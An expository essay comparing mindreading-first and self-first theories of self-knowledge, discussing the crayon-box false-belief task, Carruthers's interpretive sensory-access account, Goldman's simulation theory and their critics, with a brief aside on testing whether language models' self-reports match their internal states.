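# Does self-knowledge come from reading other minds, or the reverse? Mindreading-first and self-first accounts

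## The question and the terms it needs

People explain what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to them, and they attribute the same kinds of states to themselves. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how these two abilities are related. On mindreading-first accounts, people know their own minds by applying to themselves the ability they use to read others. On self-first accounts, people have access to their own states first and understand others by projecting those states onto them.

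The unexpected contents task takes a few minutes and tests preschool children's ability to read other minds and to know their own. An experimenter shows a child a closed crayon box and asks what is inside. After the child says crayons, the experimenter takes out some small birthday candles, shows them to her, puts them back and closes the box. The experimenter then asks the "other question", which is what someone outside the room who has never seen the box, such as her father, will think is in it. The "self question" asks what the child herself thought was in the box before she saw the candles. The right answer to both is "crayons".

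*Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) describes the version that Sobel's laboratory at Brown University gave to 1,231 children aged three to five. The experimenter always asked the other question first, about a caregiver or friend named before the box appeared. If a child said nothing or "I don't know", the experimenter asked for a guess. As a final control question, the experimenter asked what was really in the box, to check that the child had kept track of the candles. Other laboratories reverse the order of the two main questions or change the materials. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes a version in which a container for Smarties, a British candy, holds a pencil.

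Both answers are the same word, so getting them right does not show how a child reached them. She might know that people who see only the outside of a box believe the label, and apply this to both her father and her earlier self. She might remember her own mistake and assume he would make it too. Or she might use one ability for herself and an unrelated one for him. The dispute is over whether she uses a single capacity to answer both questions and, if so, which use of it came first.

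### Terms

Mindreading is the attribution of mental states such as beliefs, desires and knowledge to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the local grocery. Anyone who attributes this desire and belief to Steve can explain why he has gone out, work out where he is heading and meet him there.

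Psychologists often say "theory of mind" instead of "mindreading", but the phrase has two problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it seems to assume people read minds by using a theory, which is only one of the proposed accounts. The phrase also often covers understanding one's own mind. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, defines it as an everyday ability to understand how mental states shape one's own actions as well as other people's. This definition treats understanding oneself and understanding others as one ability, but whether they are one ability is the question in dispute. It is safer to use "mindreading" only for other people and "self-attribution" for ascribing a mental state to oneself, in thought or in words.

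Most of the argument concerns propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content can be stated in a that-clause. The father believes that the box holds crayons, and the child may hope that it does. A pain has no such content, and neither does the bare look of something red. The difference matters because some theorists accept that people know their pains and mental images directly but deny that they know their beliefs and decisions that way.

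A child who thinks that the box holds candles is representing the box. If she also thinks that Dad believes it holds crayons, she is representing his representation of the box, which psychologists call metarepresentation. She can hold both thoughts without contradiction because only the first is her own view of the contents. She also needs metarepresentation for the self question, since her earlier belief was false. The representation can also be outside the mind, as when a walker realizes that her old map shows a bridge that has since collapsed. Researchers disagree about how much understanding the word implies. The psychologist Josef Perner uses it for a child's conscious grasp of what representations are, while the psychologist Alan Leslie uses it for a data structure that some unconscious mechanism computes. A claim that an infant or a machine metarepresents can therefore be quite strong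 or fairly weak.

Metacognition is the monitoring or judging of one's own mental states. A student uses it when she decides that she does not yet know her French verbs and goes over them again. It is explicit if she reports the judgment and implicit if a researcher only infers it from her behavior, such as how much she will bet on an answer. When the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) compares metacognition with mindreading in *How we know our own minds*, he focuses more narrowly on how people come to know their own attitudes. An animal that bets sensibly might have no thoughts about its own attitudes.

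Introspection is access to one's own current mental states without interpreting one's behavior, speech or circumstances. *The Opacity of Mind*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Carruthers, points out that a man may have to notice how he behaves to find out that he is vain, but he need not watch himself to know that he is thinking about the weather. Even the second case may involve interpretation, though most people would call it introspection. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that a person can learn what he is thinking from his silent speech to himself, and Carruthers also treats inner speech as important evidence. If the man hears "it's going to rain" in his head and takes this as a sign that he believes it, he has interpreted speech, even though nobody else could have heard it.

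By this definition, the self question does not test introspection alone, because it asks about a belief the child has already given up and has to remember or reconstruct. Sobel suggests that for older children it has become largely a test of memory.

### Four senses of "first"

The claim that self-knowledge or mindreading comes first could be about childhood, evolution, the steps of a single judgment, or where mental concepts come from. A theorist can accept the claim in one sense and reject it in another.

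The crayon box bears most directly on the developmental sense of "first", which concerns which ability a child has earlier. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich cite evidence that children attribute knowledge and ignorance to themselves before they attribute them to others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a separate mechanism detects one's own states and that mindreading does not depend on it. On their view, the self can therefore come first in development without coming first in processing, so they do not conclude that children read others by way of themselves.

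Priority in evolution is about why natural selection favored an ability. Carruthers thinks that the mindreading faculty evolved for dealing with other people and that self-knowledge is a further use of it. He argues that data from childhood do not help us choose between the accounts, and he does not base his view on the order in which children acquire the two abilities. A child who uses a single faculty for both might begin to answer both crayon-box questions in the same month. She might even do better on the question about herself for a while, because she has more evidence about herself than about an absent father.

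In a single judgment, one step may have to precede another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman divides mindreading into three stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out. Take a chess player trying to guess her opponent's next move:

1. She imagines being in the opponent's place and lets her own decision-making run on pretend beliefs and goals until it yields a pretend decision.
2. She introspects that decision and classifies it as a decision.
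3. She attributes the decision to her opponent.

Access to oneself precedes the attribution every time, for a grandmaster as much as for a child. Goldman also believes that self-attribution comes earlier in childhood, but that is a separate claim. Even if a child acquired everything needed for all three stages in one week, the stages would still occur in the same order.

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that people come to understand mental phenomena by acquiring a folk theory of the mind from their culture, not through direct access to an inner life. Even if he was right about where the concept of belief comes from, it does not follow that an adult who already has the concept must study her own behavior to find out what she believes. Similarly, a child who learns the word "headache" from her mother may not need her mother to tell her when she has one.

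The four senses limit what any single experiment can show. Suppose three-year-olds did much better on the self question than on the other question. This result would support the view that self-attribution develops first, but it would have little bearing on Sellars's claim about concepts. It would support Goldman's three stages only with a further argument that the children were using their self-knowledge to answer for the absent person.

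### Four models

Carruthers sorts the main positions into four models, which differ in how many mechanisms they include and in whether people can introspect their own attitudes.

- Two independent mechanisms: people read others with one mechanism and detect their own attitudes with another, so that either could in principle fail while the other went on working.
- One mechanism with two modes of access: a single faculty produces all thoughts about attitudes, and it gets its information about other people from perception and its information about oneself from introspection.
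- Metacognition is prior: people can introspect their own attitudes to begin with, and they read others by drawing on that access together with simulation, which means running their own mental processes on pretend inputs.
- Mindreading is prior: people have one faculty for interpreting others, and they learn their own attitudes by turning it on themselves, without introspecting them.

Only the last model, which Carruthers defends, rules out introspection of propositional attitudes. He still allows introspection of perceptual and imagistic events, so a person can know directly that she is picturing a crayon box but must infer, quickly and unconsciously, that she believes there are crayons in it. This makes his model harder to distinguish from the one with two modes of access than the labels suggest. Both posit a single faculty, and both predict that damage to it would impair self-attribution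 and mindreading together. They differ on whether the faculty receives any information about a person's own beliefs and decisions other than through interpretation.

The four models are useful but don't cover every possible view. None describes the view that people know their own attitudes only by interpretation, but interpret themselves using a different mechanism from the one they use to read others. Robert Gordon, one of the founders of simulation theory, is also hard to place. Like Goldman, he thinks that people read others by simulating them, but his account has no stage at which the simulator introspects her own state.

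### Three things that pass for self-representation

In Gordon's version of simulation theory, a mind can use itself without having any thoughts about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains simulation with an example from Stich and Nichols. An engineer can predict how an airplane will behave in certain weather by working from aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model of the plane and see what it does. In simulation, the simulator's own mind serves as the model. By default, the simulator makes no adjustments and treats the other person's world as the one she sees herself. For Gordon, much of this happens without introspection and without any concept of belief or desire. A cook does something similar when she tastes the soup to find out whether her guests will think it too salty, because she uses her own sense of taste while thinking about the soup rather than about herself.

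Attributing a particular mental state to oneself takes more. A child who says "I thought there were crayons" represents herself as having had a belief with a certain content. Nichols and Stich propose a mechanism that would make this fairly simple. It copies the content of a belief the person already has, puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ...", and stores the result as another belief. The person doesn't need to know what else she believes or what she is like.

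An integrated model of oneself would include that kind of knowledge. A person with such a model can connect her mistake about the crayons with her present knowledge of the candles, her habit of trusting labels and her intention to look inside next time, and she takes all of these to belong to one individual who persists over time. A four-year-old can answer the self question correctly with very little of such a model.

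Writers use "self-representation" for several things, but in the strict sense it means representing oneself as having mental states. Attributing a single mental state to oneself is enough. Using one's own mental processes as a stand-in for another person's is not enough, and an integrated model of oneself is much more than the term requires.

Whether an AI that is good at modeling others will also represent itself depends heavily on which of these we mean. A language model might reliably predict what a customer will believe after reading a misleading notice by running its usual text-predicting process on the information the customer has, much as the cook uses her tongue. Its success with customers would then be no evidence that it attributes anything to itself. To find out whether it does, a researcher would need to check its statements about its own states against those states, since a system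 trained on human writing can produce the sentence "I thought the file was there" whether or not it ever represented the file. A model that passed this check for one belief at a time might still have no picture of its own goals, habits and limits that lasts from one conversation to the next.

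## Theories that put reading others first

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others. A woman who wonders whether her brother is jealous considers what he says, how he says it and what he avoids doing. To find out whether she is jealous herself, she considers the same things about her own behaviour. Ryle accepted that she usually does better in her own case, but he thought this was because she has more evidence rather than a different way of knowing. She is always present when she acts, and she hears what she says silently to herself.

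This is plausible for jealousy and vanity, but less so for a thought that has just crossed her mind, which she can usually report without any sense of having looked for evidence. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars used a story he called a myth to describe how such reports might arise. He imagined a community whose language has words for public objects and for what people say and do, but none for thoughts. A genius named Jones notices that people often behave intelligently while saying nothing. To explain this, he supposes that something like speech goes on inside them and causes both the silent behavior and the remarks that sometimes follow. He calls these inner episodes thoughts.

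Jones teaches the theory to his neighbors, who use it to explain one another and then themselves. At first, Dick says "I'm thinking that it will rain" only on evidence that Tom could also have used, such as Dick going to fetch his coat. Jones approves when Dick's behavior fits the remark, and in time Dick learns to make such remarks correctly without observing his own behavior.

By the end of the story, Dick can report his thoughts quickly and directly, although his concept of a thought came from a theory about behavior. So Sellars thinks reading others comes first only as the source of mental concepts. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich (2004) trace the modern philosophical attack on special access to one's own mind to Sellars, and add that a more recent attack came from developmental psychology.

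### One theory for everyone

In *How we know our minds* (1993), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik rejected the common view that people know their own psychological states from experience and other people's by inference. According to her theory-theory, a child works out how minds operate roughly as a scientist would. The child supposes that there are states she cannot observe, such as beliefs, uses them to explain what people do, and revises her ideas when the explanations fail. She applies this single theory to herself as well as to everyone else.

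Gopnik argues that if children knew their own mental states directly from experience, they should be able to report them even while they were still confused about other people's. But she cites evidence that many three-year-olds wrongly report psychological states they were in only moments earlier, and that they have similar trouble with other people's states. At about four, children come to understand that a belief represents the world and can misrepresent it, and their answers about themselves and about others both change. Gopnik concludes that children use the same theory to answer both kinds of question.

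She then has to explain why knowing one's own mind doesn't feel like applying a theory. She answers that expertise often produces an illusion of direct perception. A beginner at chess has to work out that a bishop will attack her queen once the knight moves. A master glances at the board and seems to see the threat. He is actually inferring it from the rules and from thousands of earlier games, but too quickly to notice any steps. Adults have had even more practice at applying their theory of mind to themselves, so they seem to perceive their own beliefs directly even though they are inferring them.

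The chess comparison rebuts one common argument for direct access, that people would notice if they were inferring their own beliefs. Chess masters make inferences without noticing them, and people might do the same when they report their beliefs. But the comparison gives no positive reason to think they do, because a process with no steps would feel the same. Gopnik's case therefore depends on the children's errors, which a defender of direct access can explain differently. A three-year-old who says she thinks there are pencils in the box may have direct access to that thought and lack only the idea that it is a representation, which can fail to match what is in the box. She would need the same idea to answer questions about what her father thinks, so her answers about both would improve at the same time even if she had direct access only to her own thoughts.

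People may also know their own minds when they have no obvious evidence to apply a theory to. The chess master has a board in front of him, but a woman sitting alone in silence may know perfectly well that she has decided to sell her house.

### The interpretive sensory-access account

In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers (2011) holds that a single mindreading faculty produces all our knowledge of propositional attitudes, whether our own or other people's. He thinks this faculty evolved for social life, whereas Gopnik thinks each child builds a theory of mind from evidence. Carruthers also specifies what information the faculty receives.

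Here he relies on global broadcasting, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed as a theory of consciousness. The brain processes far more sensory information than anyone notices. Attention selects some of it, which the brain then makes available to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning, emotion, speech and mindreading. The sight of a friend's frown reaches the mindreading faculty in this way, as do the sound of one's own voice and one's own feelings. Mental images and inner speech use the same sensory systems, so a sentence said silently reaches the faculty much as a spoken one would.

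According to Carruthers, the brain does not broadcast a person's beliefs and decisions. Suppose a man believes the bank closes at five and decides to leave now. The belief guides his route across town and the decision gets him out of his chair, but his mindreading faculty receives only their effects, such as a picture of the bank's locked door, a feeling of hurry and the silent words "better go". From these it produces the thought that he believes the bank closes at five and has decided to leave. The process is unconscious and so fast that he feels he knew all along.

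An objection from the philosopher Jordi Fernández, who commented on Carruthers's essay, led Carruthers to spell out the steps. Fernández pointed out that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, although he has never done anything that he could interpret as a sign of this belief. Carruthers describes what happens when someone asks a person whether she believes it:

1. She treats the question as one about Jupiter and searches her memory. She may never have stored this particular fact, but she can work it out at once from what she has stored.
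2. The result goes to the systems that produce speech, and she says, aloud or silently, "There are no clowns on Jupiter." Because the question was about belief, she may say "I believe there are no clowns on Jupiter" instead.
3. She hears her own words. Her mindreading faculty, working with her language faculty, assigns an attitude to them as it would to anyone else's, using the grammar, the tone and the context.
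4. Since there is no sign of deceit, she comes to believe that she believes there are no clowns on Jupiter.

Carruthers holds that a person can say "I believe" before she has any belief about her own beliefs, and that she learns what she believes from having said it. He agrees here with what he calls "outward looking" accounts, on which a person answers a question about her beliefs by thinking about the world.

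This answer brings Carruthers closer to his opponents than his slogans suggest. Her words came from her belief by a causal route that nobody else can use, and if nothing interferes they will be true. Fernández worries that this is the old idea of an inner sense under another name. But a person with a working inner sense ought to be able to notice when her words don't match her belief. On Carruthers's account, if a wish to feel better about her own conduct shapes the speaker's words, she will hear them, take them at face value and credit herself with a belief she doesn't have. He thinks this often happens, and he draws much of his evidence from such cases.

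Fernández also gives a harder example. He knows that he believes neither that the number of stars is even nor that it is odd. Because he has suspended judgment, he presumably says neither sentence to himself, so there seems to be nothing to interpret. Carruthers's reply addresses the clown example but not this one. He could say that a failed memory search produces the silent words "no idea", or a feeling of drawing a blank, and that the mindreading faculty interprets these. But then some signal has to carry the information that the search failed. Carruthers came to accept signals of roughly this kind more than a decade later.

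Carruthers suggests that self-knowledge doesn't feel like interpretation because the mindreading faculty contains two rules, either innate or learned. The first is that someone who thinks she is in a certain mental state is in it. The second is that someone who thinks she is not in that state is not. The rules are useful shortcuts for reading other people, since a man who thinks he is angry generally is. When people apply the rules to themselves, the rules leave no room for doubt. People stop to consider what a friend really meant when his remark is ambiguous or suspicious. They almost never do this with their own remarks, because the faculty operates as though it had direct access to the mind it belongs to, so they accept its first interpretation.

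The two rules serve the same purpose in Carruthers's account as expertise does in Gopnik's. He uses them to explain why philosophers from Aristotle to Locke thought that people's knowledge of their own thoughts was special. He rejects the explanation that they thought so because it is true, since everyday experience shows at most that people are generally reliable about themselves. Vision is generally reliable too, yet philosophers have often been skeptical about it and never, he claims, about knowledge of their own thoughts. He thinks that something other than a good track record must account for the difference.

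### The argument from architecture

Carruthers's main argument for this picture is that the mindreading faculty receives only what the brain broadcasts, which includes sensory signals but not attitudes. He concludes that the faculty can identify attitudes only by interpreting sensory signals. Critics have challenged the claims that attitudes are not broadcast and that the faculty receives only broadcast signals. They have also challenged the distinction between sensory states and attitudes on which the argument relies.

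Carruthers argues that silently saying "I'll take the train" is not itself a decision, although the speaker seems to be aware of deciding, and not just of a clue that she has decided. If she were aware of deciding, at least one kind of attitude would be conscious, and the brain would broadcast it as a sentence. On his account, a decision settles the matter, so that no more reasoning about whether to act is needed, and the sentence can't do this on its own. It leads her to the station only if an unconscious decision already lay behind it, or if she hears it, takes herself to have decided, and wants to do what she has decided to do. He concludes from this that there are hardly any conscious attitudes and no conscious agency.

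Many readers will think that a theory with this consequence contains a mistake. They can also say that his standard is too strict. If saying "I'll take the train" regularly leads her to take the train, it is reasonable to count the sentence as part of her deciding, even if other processes are also needed. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as a "decision", and no discovery about the brain's wiring would settle that part.

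Reports of thoughts without words or images pose a more empirical problem. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper and asks them to note what was in their minds when it sounded. Some report a definite thought that involved no words or pictures. If they are right, they knew a thought without any of the sensory signals that Carruthers describes. Carruthers answers that their circumstances and behavior at the time often give the mindreading faculty enough evidence to identify the thought. Because he holds that people never notice themselves interpreting, he can say this about any such report, so the reports are weak evidence against his view and don't support it either.

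Georges Rey, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, disputes the claim that the mindreading faculty receives only broadcast signals. In his comment on Carruthers's essay, Rey compares the mind to a computer that adds ".doc" to the files one program produces and ".jpg" to the files another produces. The brain might likewise attach tags to the products of judging, hoping or doubting, and the effects of these tags could let a person tell that she doubts something. Rey agrees that people make mistakes about their attitudes and that unconscious processes play a part in nearly every judgment. But he thinks people have some information about their own attitudes besides sensations, behavior and circumstances.

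Rey argues that people seem to know their own minds too well for sensory evidence to explain it. He describes lying awake with an ache in his leg and an itch in his ear, while an advertising jingle, images of Paris and the memory of a trivial encounter with a neighbor go through his mind. When people interpret one another, they rely heavily on the assumption that people act for a purpose. These passing images mostly have no purpose, so this method doesn't help him. Yet Rey is confident that he is looking forward to Paris, resents the neighbor and wishes the jingle would stop. If Carruthers were right, Rey argues, people should be less accurate about themselves when they lie still with their eyes closed than when they are active. He sees no reason to believe that they are less accurate then.

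Carruthers has two replies to the general worry about reliability. One is that people have been observing themselves all their lives. The other, from his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*, is that even a person lying still has imagery, inner speech, feelings and imagined movements to draw on, which might well be enough, especially with the help of the two rules. Rey thinks the rules don't address the puzzle, because they take a man from "he thinks he resents the neighbor" to "he resents the neighbor" without explaining how he came to think so. He also wants more than the suggestion that the other cues might be enough. Vision scientists faced a similar puzzle about how the brain recovers a three-dimensional scene from flat images on the retina, and they partly solved it by proving that a moving object's shape can be worked out from the way its image changes. Rey doubts that anyone will find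 a comparable way to work out resentment from cues such as an itch, a jingle and a memory.

Rey's objection depends on the assumption that people are accurate in such cases, and he says he knows of no studies that measure this. He points instead to indirect signs, such as when a man suddenly feels guilty about an unpaid bill and later pays it. But we would expect the same behavior if the man had merely interpreted himself as feeling guilty, since people who think they feel guilty about a bill tend to pay it. His later memory of the guilt could also be a memory of the interpretation.

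Carruthers considers it an entirely open empirical question whether people are as bad at reading themselves as they are at reading others. He does deny the traditional idea that other people are not normally in a position to correct what someone says about her own thoughts. He says that being right about oneself 80 percent of the time and about others 75 percent of the time, to use invented figures, would not give anyone that kind of authority. His account therefore allows people to read themselves better than they read others, but high accuracy when sensory evidence was scarce would count against it. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, notes that Carruthers counts new predictions among the theory's advantages, and Rey's example of the sleepless man suggests an obvious one to test.

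A more philosophical objection also concerns reliability. Suppose Fernández hears himself say silently that university fees should not go up. To conclude that he believes it, he seems to need some reason to think that his inner speech matches his beliefs. He could have checked this in the past only if he had some other way of knowing what he believed. Carruthers replies that people don't run such checks on their friends either. They accept that a friend believes what he says unless something seems wrong, and they thereby know what he believes, provided this way of forming beliefs is generally reliable. The same goes for their own inner speech. This is a good reply for anyone who thinks a reliable process is enough for knowledge, but it makes the missing measurements of reliability more important.

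### Sensory states and the Sellarsian objection

Carruthers accepts that people can introspect what they see, hear, feel and imagine, because he holds that the brain broadcasts these states to the mindreading faculty. When a woman looks at a red box, the faculty receives the percept itself and can produce the thought "I'm seeing a red box" without any information about her behavior or situation. Her belief about what is in the box is different, because the faculty receives only the belief's effects.

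Followers of Sellars think this exception is a mistake. In the second part of Sellars's myth, Jones wants to explain why people sometimes seem to see a red object when none is there. He supposes that they have inner states called sense impressions, which resemble the states that red objects normally cause. The idea of a sensory state is therefore as much a part of his theory as the idea of a thought. These followers argue that if people know their thoughts by applying a theory to themselves, they know their sensory states the same way, so all self-attribution is interpretation.

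The objection does not depend on the myth. A percept of a red box carries information about a box. To move from that percept to the thought that someone is seeing the box, the perceiver needs the concept of seeing. She must also tell seeing apart from imagining and remembering, which is not always easy. A woman who wakes in the night may be unsure whether she heard the phone or dreamed it, and may settle the question by checking whether anyone called. Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, makes a related argument from economy that the basic architecture Carruthers describes for reading other people could also serve for reading oneself, without a separate mechanism.

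Carruthers can grant that the woman needs the concept of seeing and still defend his distinction, because it concerns the evidence she needs. She ordinarily needs only the percept to know that she is seeing a red box, but she needs something other than the belief to know that she believes the box holds crayons. Most reports of what one sees therefore count as introspection, even if the concept of seeing originally came from a theory, though the woman with the phone shows that some do not. The difference between sensory states and attitudes seems to be more a matter of degree than Carruthers's labels imply.

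If the Sellarsians are right, however, the mindreading-first view extends further, and their position doesn't support the claim that people introspect their beliefs. Interpretation needs some information to start from, but this need not be something the person knows without interpreting. A fielder uses what he sees to catch a ball without first judging that he is seeing it, and the mindreading faculty could use a percept in the same way.

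### The argument from evolution

Few people dispute the starting point of Carruthers's evolutionary argument, that members of a social species do better if they can anticipate rivals, coordinate with partners and spot cheats. Natural selection would therefore have favored mindreading. He adds that a faculty for these tasks needs information about other people, which the senses supply, but not a connection to its owner's beliefs and decisions.

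Simulation theorists will object to this last step. If people read others by making pretend decisions and then recognizing what they have decided, as Goldman thinks, a mindreader needs a connection to her own decisions. Carruthers can reply that people sometimes do put themselves in another's place, but that the pretend decision would show up in imagery or inner speech, which the mindreading faculty would then interpret. But this reply depends on his account of the mind's architecture, so the evolutionary argument can't be an independent reason to accept that account.

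Carruthers also argues that natural selection would have favored a separate ability to detect one's own attitudes only if that ability had some benefit of its own. The benefit usually suggested is that it helped our ancestors monitor and correct their own learning and reasoning. Carruthers thinks people are not good enough at this for the ability to have evolved for that purpose. He concludes that self-knowledge is a by-product of mindreading.

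A social benefit might better explain why self-knowledge evolved. Some cognitive scientists have proposed that people can say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful" because this helps them work together. Two hunters who have each glimpsed an animal will choose a better direction if they can compare how confident they are. This benefit could lead natural selection to favor knowledge of one's own states as well as other people's. The proposal is less damaging to Carruthers's view than it first appears, because hunters who tell each other how confident they are must already take an interest in what the other thinks. Natural selection could have improved an existing mindreading faculty for use on oneself without adding any direct access to attitudes.

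Animals present the most serious difficulty. If some of them monitor their own uncertainty but can barely read other minds, metacognition came first in evolution. Critics of Carruthers's 2009 article accused him of a double standard for explaining away the experiments on animal metacognition while accepting the ones on animal mindreading. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, defended simpler explanations that don't require animals to represent anything about their own minds. On their account, an animal that acts as if it were uncertain is estimating a risk in the world, and one that looks for information has something like curiosity about its environment.

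Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams later gave up part of this position in *Model-free metacognition* (2022), which distinguishes two forms of metacognition. In the model-based form, a thinker uses at least a simplified model of her own mind. In the model-free form, she represents one of her mental states or processes without such a model. They still find no good evidence of model-based metacognition in animals. They argue that studies of people suggest that human judgments about one's own mind share no resources with performance on the kinds of behavioral test that researchers give to animals.

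But they accept two kinds of model-free metacognition. Curiosity and the signals that accompany a failed search of memory involve a representation whose content is "unknown". Decisions about how much mental effort to make depend on a signal that rises and falls with the load on the brain's resources for controlled thinking. Many other animals also make such decisions, so a monkey could represent how hard its mind is working without having any idea that it has a mind.

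In *How does metacognition work?*, the philosopher Joëlle Proust defends a rival view that gives such signals a much larger role. She holds that thinkers use cues and feelings to evaluate their own mental activity, without access to the content of their thoughts. A commenter on her post suggested that her view is not far from Carruthers's, since both deny direct access to attitudes and their contents. But Proust thinks metacognition is fundamentally a matter of these feelings, while Carruthers treats human metacognition as a use of mindreading.

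The 2022 paper is compatible with Carruthers's claim about beliefs and decisions, because an animal can receive a signal that means "unknown" without learning that it lacks a belief. Carruthers can also use the paper to answer Fernández about the stars, since the failed search could produce a signal that a person then puts into words. But he can no longer argue that self-monitoring of any kind would have had little evolutionary benefit. He needs the narrower claim that simple signals of ignorance and effort gave animals most of the benefit, so direct access to attitudes would have added too little for it to evolve.

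## Theories that put access to oneself first, and theories that deny priority

Unlike Carruthers, Alvin Goldman thinks people have direct access to their own beliefs and decisions and rely on it to understand others. In *Simulating Minds* (2006), he argues that people often predict what someone else will think or do by going through a similar mental process themselves and noticing the result.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank is standing outside the Central Café. He wants a beer and believes he can buy one there. Suppose his sister, at home on her sofa, wants to predict what he will do. The three stages that the chess player went through become four steps if creating the pretend states counts as a step of its own:

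1. She creates pretend states to match Frank's. She imagines wanting a beer and believing that she can buy one at the café, though she isn't thirsty and knows she is at home.
2. She runs her own decision-making process on these pretend states. It works as it does when she decides something for herself, except that the result doesn't lead to action. She reaches a pretend decision to go into the café and stays on the sofa.
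3. She introspects the pretend decision and classifies it as a decision.
4. She attributes that decision to Frank.

A theory-theorist would say that someone predicting another person's decision applies a general rule that people usually decide to do what they believe will get them what they want. Goldman replies that the predictor needn't know this rule, because her own decisions already follow it.

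She needs the introspective step. For a moment she has something like a decision, but it isn't yet a thought about Frank, or even about decisions. To judge that Frank has decided to go in, she must recognize what kind of state she is in. This step, which some other simulation theorists reject, makes Goldman's theory a self-first account.

Goldman applies the same pattern to emotions, which people can simulate without trying. When Lisa sees John's disgusted face, the sight produces a similar disgust in her. She recognizes it and attributes disgust to John. Goldman calls this low-level simulation, and Carruthers agrees that the case for simulation is strong here. But such examples don't settle much about self-knowledge, because both think people can introspect their feelings, and they disagree about beliefs and decisions.

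### How a person would recognize her own decision

In the early 1990s, Goldman suggested that people identify their mental states by how those states feel. This is plausible for headaches, and perhaps for surprise. Nichols and Stich object that a person might recognize from a feeling that she is in doubt, but not what she doubts. She could identify what she doubts by feeling only if every possible content had its own feel, so that thinking about prime numbers felt different from thinking about any other subject.

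By 2006, Goldman held that introspection responds to a mental state's neural properties, rather than to feelings, and classifies the state as a belief, a decision and so on without drawing on a theory of mind. On this account, introspection doesn't have to identify the state's content, because the mind can reuse that content in a thought about the state. If the sister's pretend decision is to go into the café, the same content can appear in her thought about that decision.

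In *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, John Michael describes Goldman's tentative proposal for how introspection tells attitudes apart, which avoids supposing that the brain has a separate marker for each one. Introspection would respond to how certain the person is, how positive or negative her state is, and what she feels in her body. Hope would be positive and uncertain, perhaps with a faster heartbeat, and despair would be negative and nearly certain.

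These three scales separate hope from despair quite well, but it is less clear that they can separate an intention from a welcome expectation. A woman who intends to leave her job may be just as certain and just as pleased as one who knows she is about to lose it. This is a serious gap, because the sister has to recognize decisions to predict what Frank will do.

Goldman also thinks that this inner classification provides the core of a mental concept. On his view, a child first has a label for her own decisions and later adds what she learns about how decisions come about. He therefore puts the self first in how we acquire mental concepts as well as in each judgment, the reverse of Sellars's story.

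### When one's own beliefs leak in

Suppose the sister knows that the café ran out of beer an hour ago, but Frank doesn't. She has to keep this belief out of the simulation, which simulation theorists call quarantining. If she fails, she will wrongly predict that he will walk past. Quarantining takes effort, so Goldman expects people to make egocentric errors, attributing to others what they would think or want themselves.

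Someone simulating another person must sometimes set aside more than a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone trying to predict how an acquaintance will vote. One candidate seems so obviously better to her that if she only imagines herself in the voting booth, she arrives at her own choice, not the acquaintance's. To do better, she may have to recall how the acquaintance talks, dresses and eats, and imagine being that sort of person.

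Simulation theorists cite egocentric errors as evidence for their view, but other accounts can also explain them. Alan Leslie and his colleagues hold that the mindreading mechanism assumes by default that people's beliefs are true and has to override this assumption to attribute a false one. Since the mindreader judges what is true by her own beliefs, a failure to override the assumption would produce the same error as letting those beliefs leak into a simulation.

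Quarantine also affects what Goldman should predict about the crayon box. A child who has seen the candles must set that knowledge aside to say what her father will think is in the box, and also to say what she thought herself, since that question concerns a past belief. So his theory predicts no clear advantage on the question about herself unless she remembers her earlier belief. It does imply that she should be able to recognize her own current beliefs before she can attribute beliefs to other people by simulation.

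### Harris's account of childhood

The developmental psychologist Paul Harris used this idea of adjustment to explain how mindreading improves with age. On his account, a child's default settings are the world as she knows it and her own attitudes toward it. She understands other people by imagining their situations and attitudes, which gets harder the more defaults she has to override.

An infant who catches her mother's alarm at a barking dog does not have to override either setting. A toddler who understands that her brother wants the olives she hates has to imagine a different attitude toward something real. In the crayon-box task, the child has to imagine that her father takes as real something she knows to be false. Harris can therefore explain why children understand desires before false beliefs by saying that they get better at imagining, without supposing that they acquire a new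 theory at about four.

Harris starts from the child's awareness of her own attitudes, but he too would expect a question about her own past belief to be roughly as hard for her as one about someone else's belief. She has to imagine her way back to a belief she has given up, much as she has to imagine another person's. Children's similar failures on the two questions, which Gopnik cites as evidence for a single theory of mind, therefore don't favor her view over Harris's.

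If an experimenter asks the child what she thinks is in the box now, she can say "candles" just by thinking about the box. Her answer therefore may not show direct access to her belief, even though a question about her present belief seems to be a fairer test of such access.

### Does Goldman need a theory after all?

Carruthers complains that Goldman's standard for simulation theory is too easy to meet. In his book, Goldman treats the theory as successful as long as simulation plays some part in mindreading, and many theory-theorists now agree that it does. Carruthers thinks Goldman should have concentrated on showing that knowledge of oneself is the foundation for reading others.

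Goldman himself accepts that people use theory to help choose what to simulate. Suppose Frank goes into a café and leaves without ordering. On Goldman's account, an observer explains this by trying out imagined beliefs and desires until some of them produce a decision to leave. But Frank could have forgotten his wallet, seen someone he wanted to avoid, hated the music, or left for many other reasons, so the observer needs some knowledge of people to decide which to try.

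Carruthers argues that if knowledge of how beliefs and desires work is innate or comes from observing others, Goldman's theory no longer differs from a theory-theory that includes simulation. To keep the self first, Goldman must say that people learn this from their own case. Carruthers would then expect children to start explaining and predicting behavior at widely different ages, depending on their general intelligence, but he says they don't.

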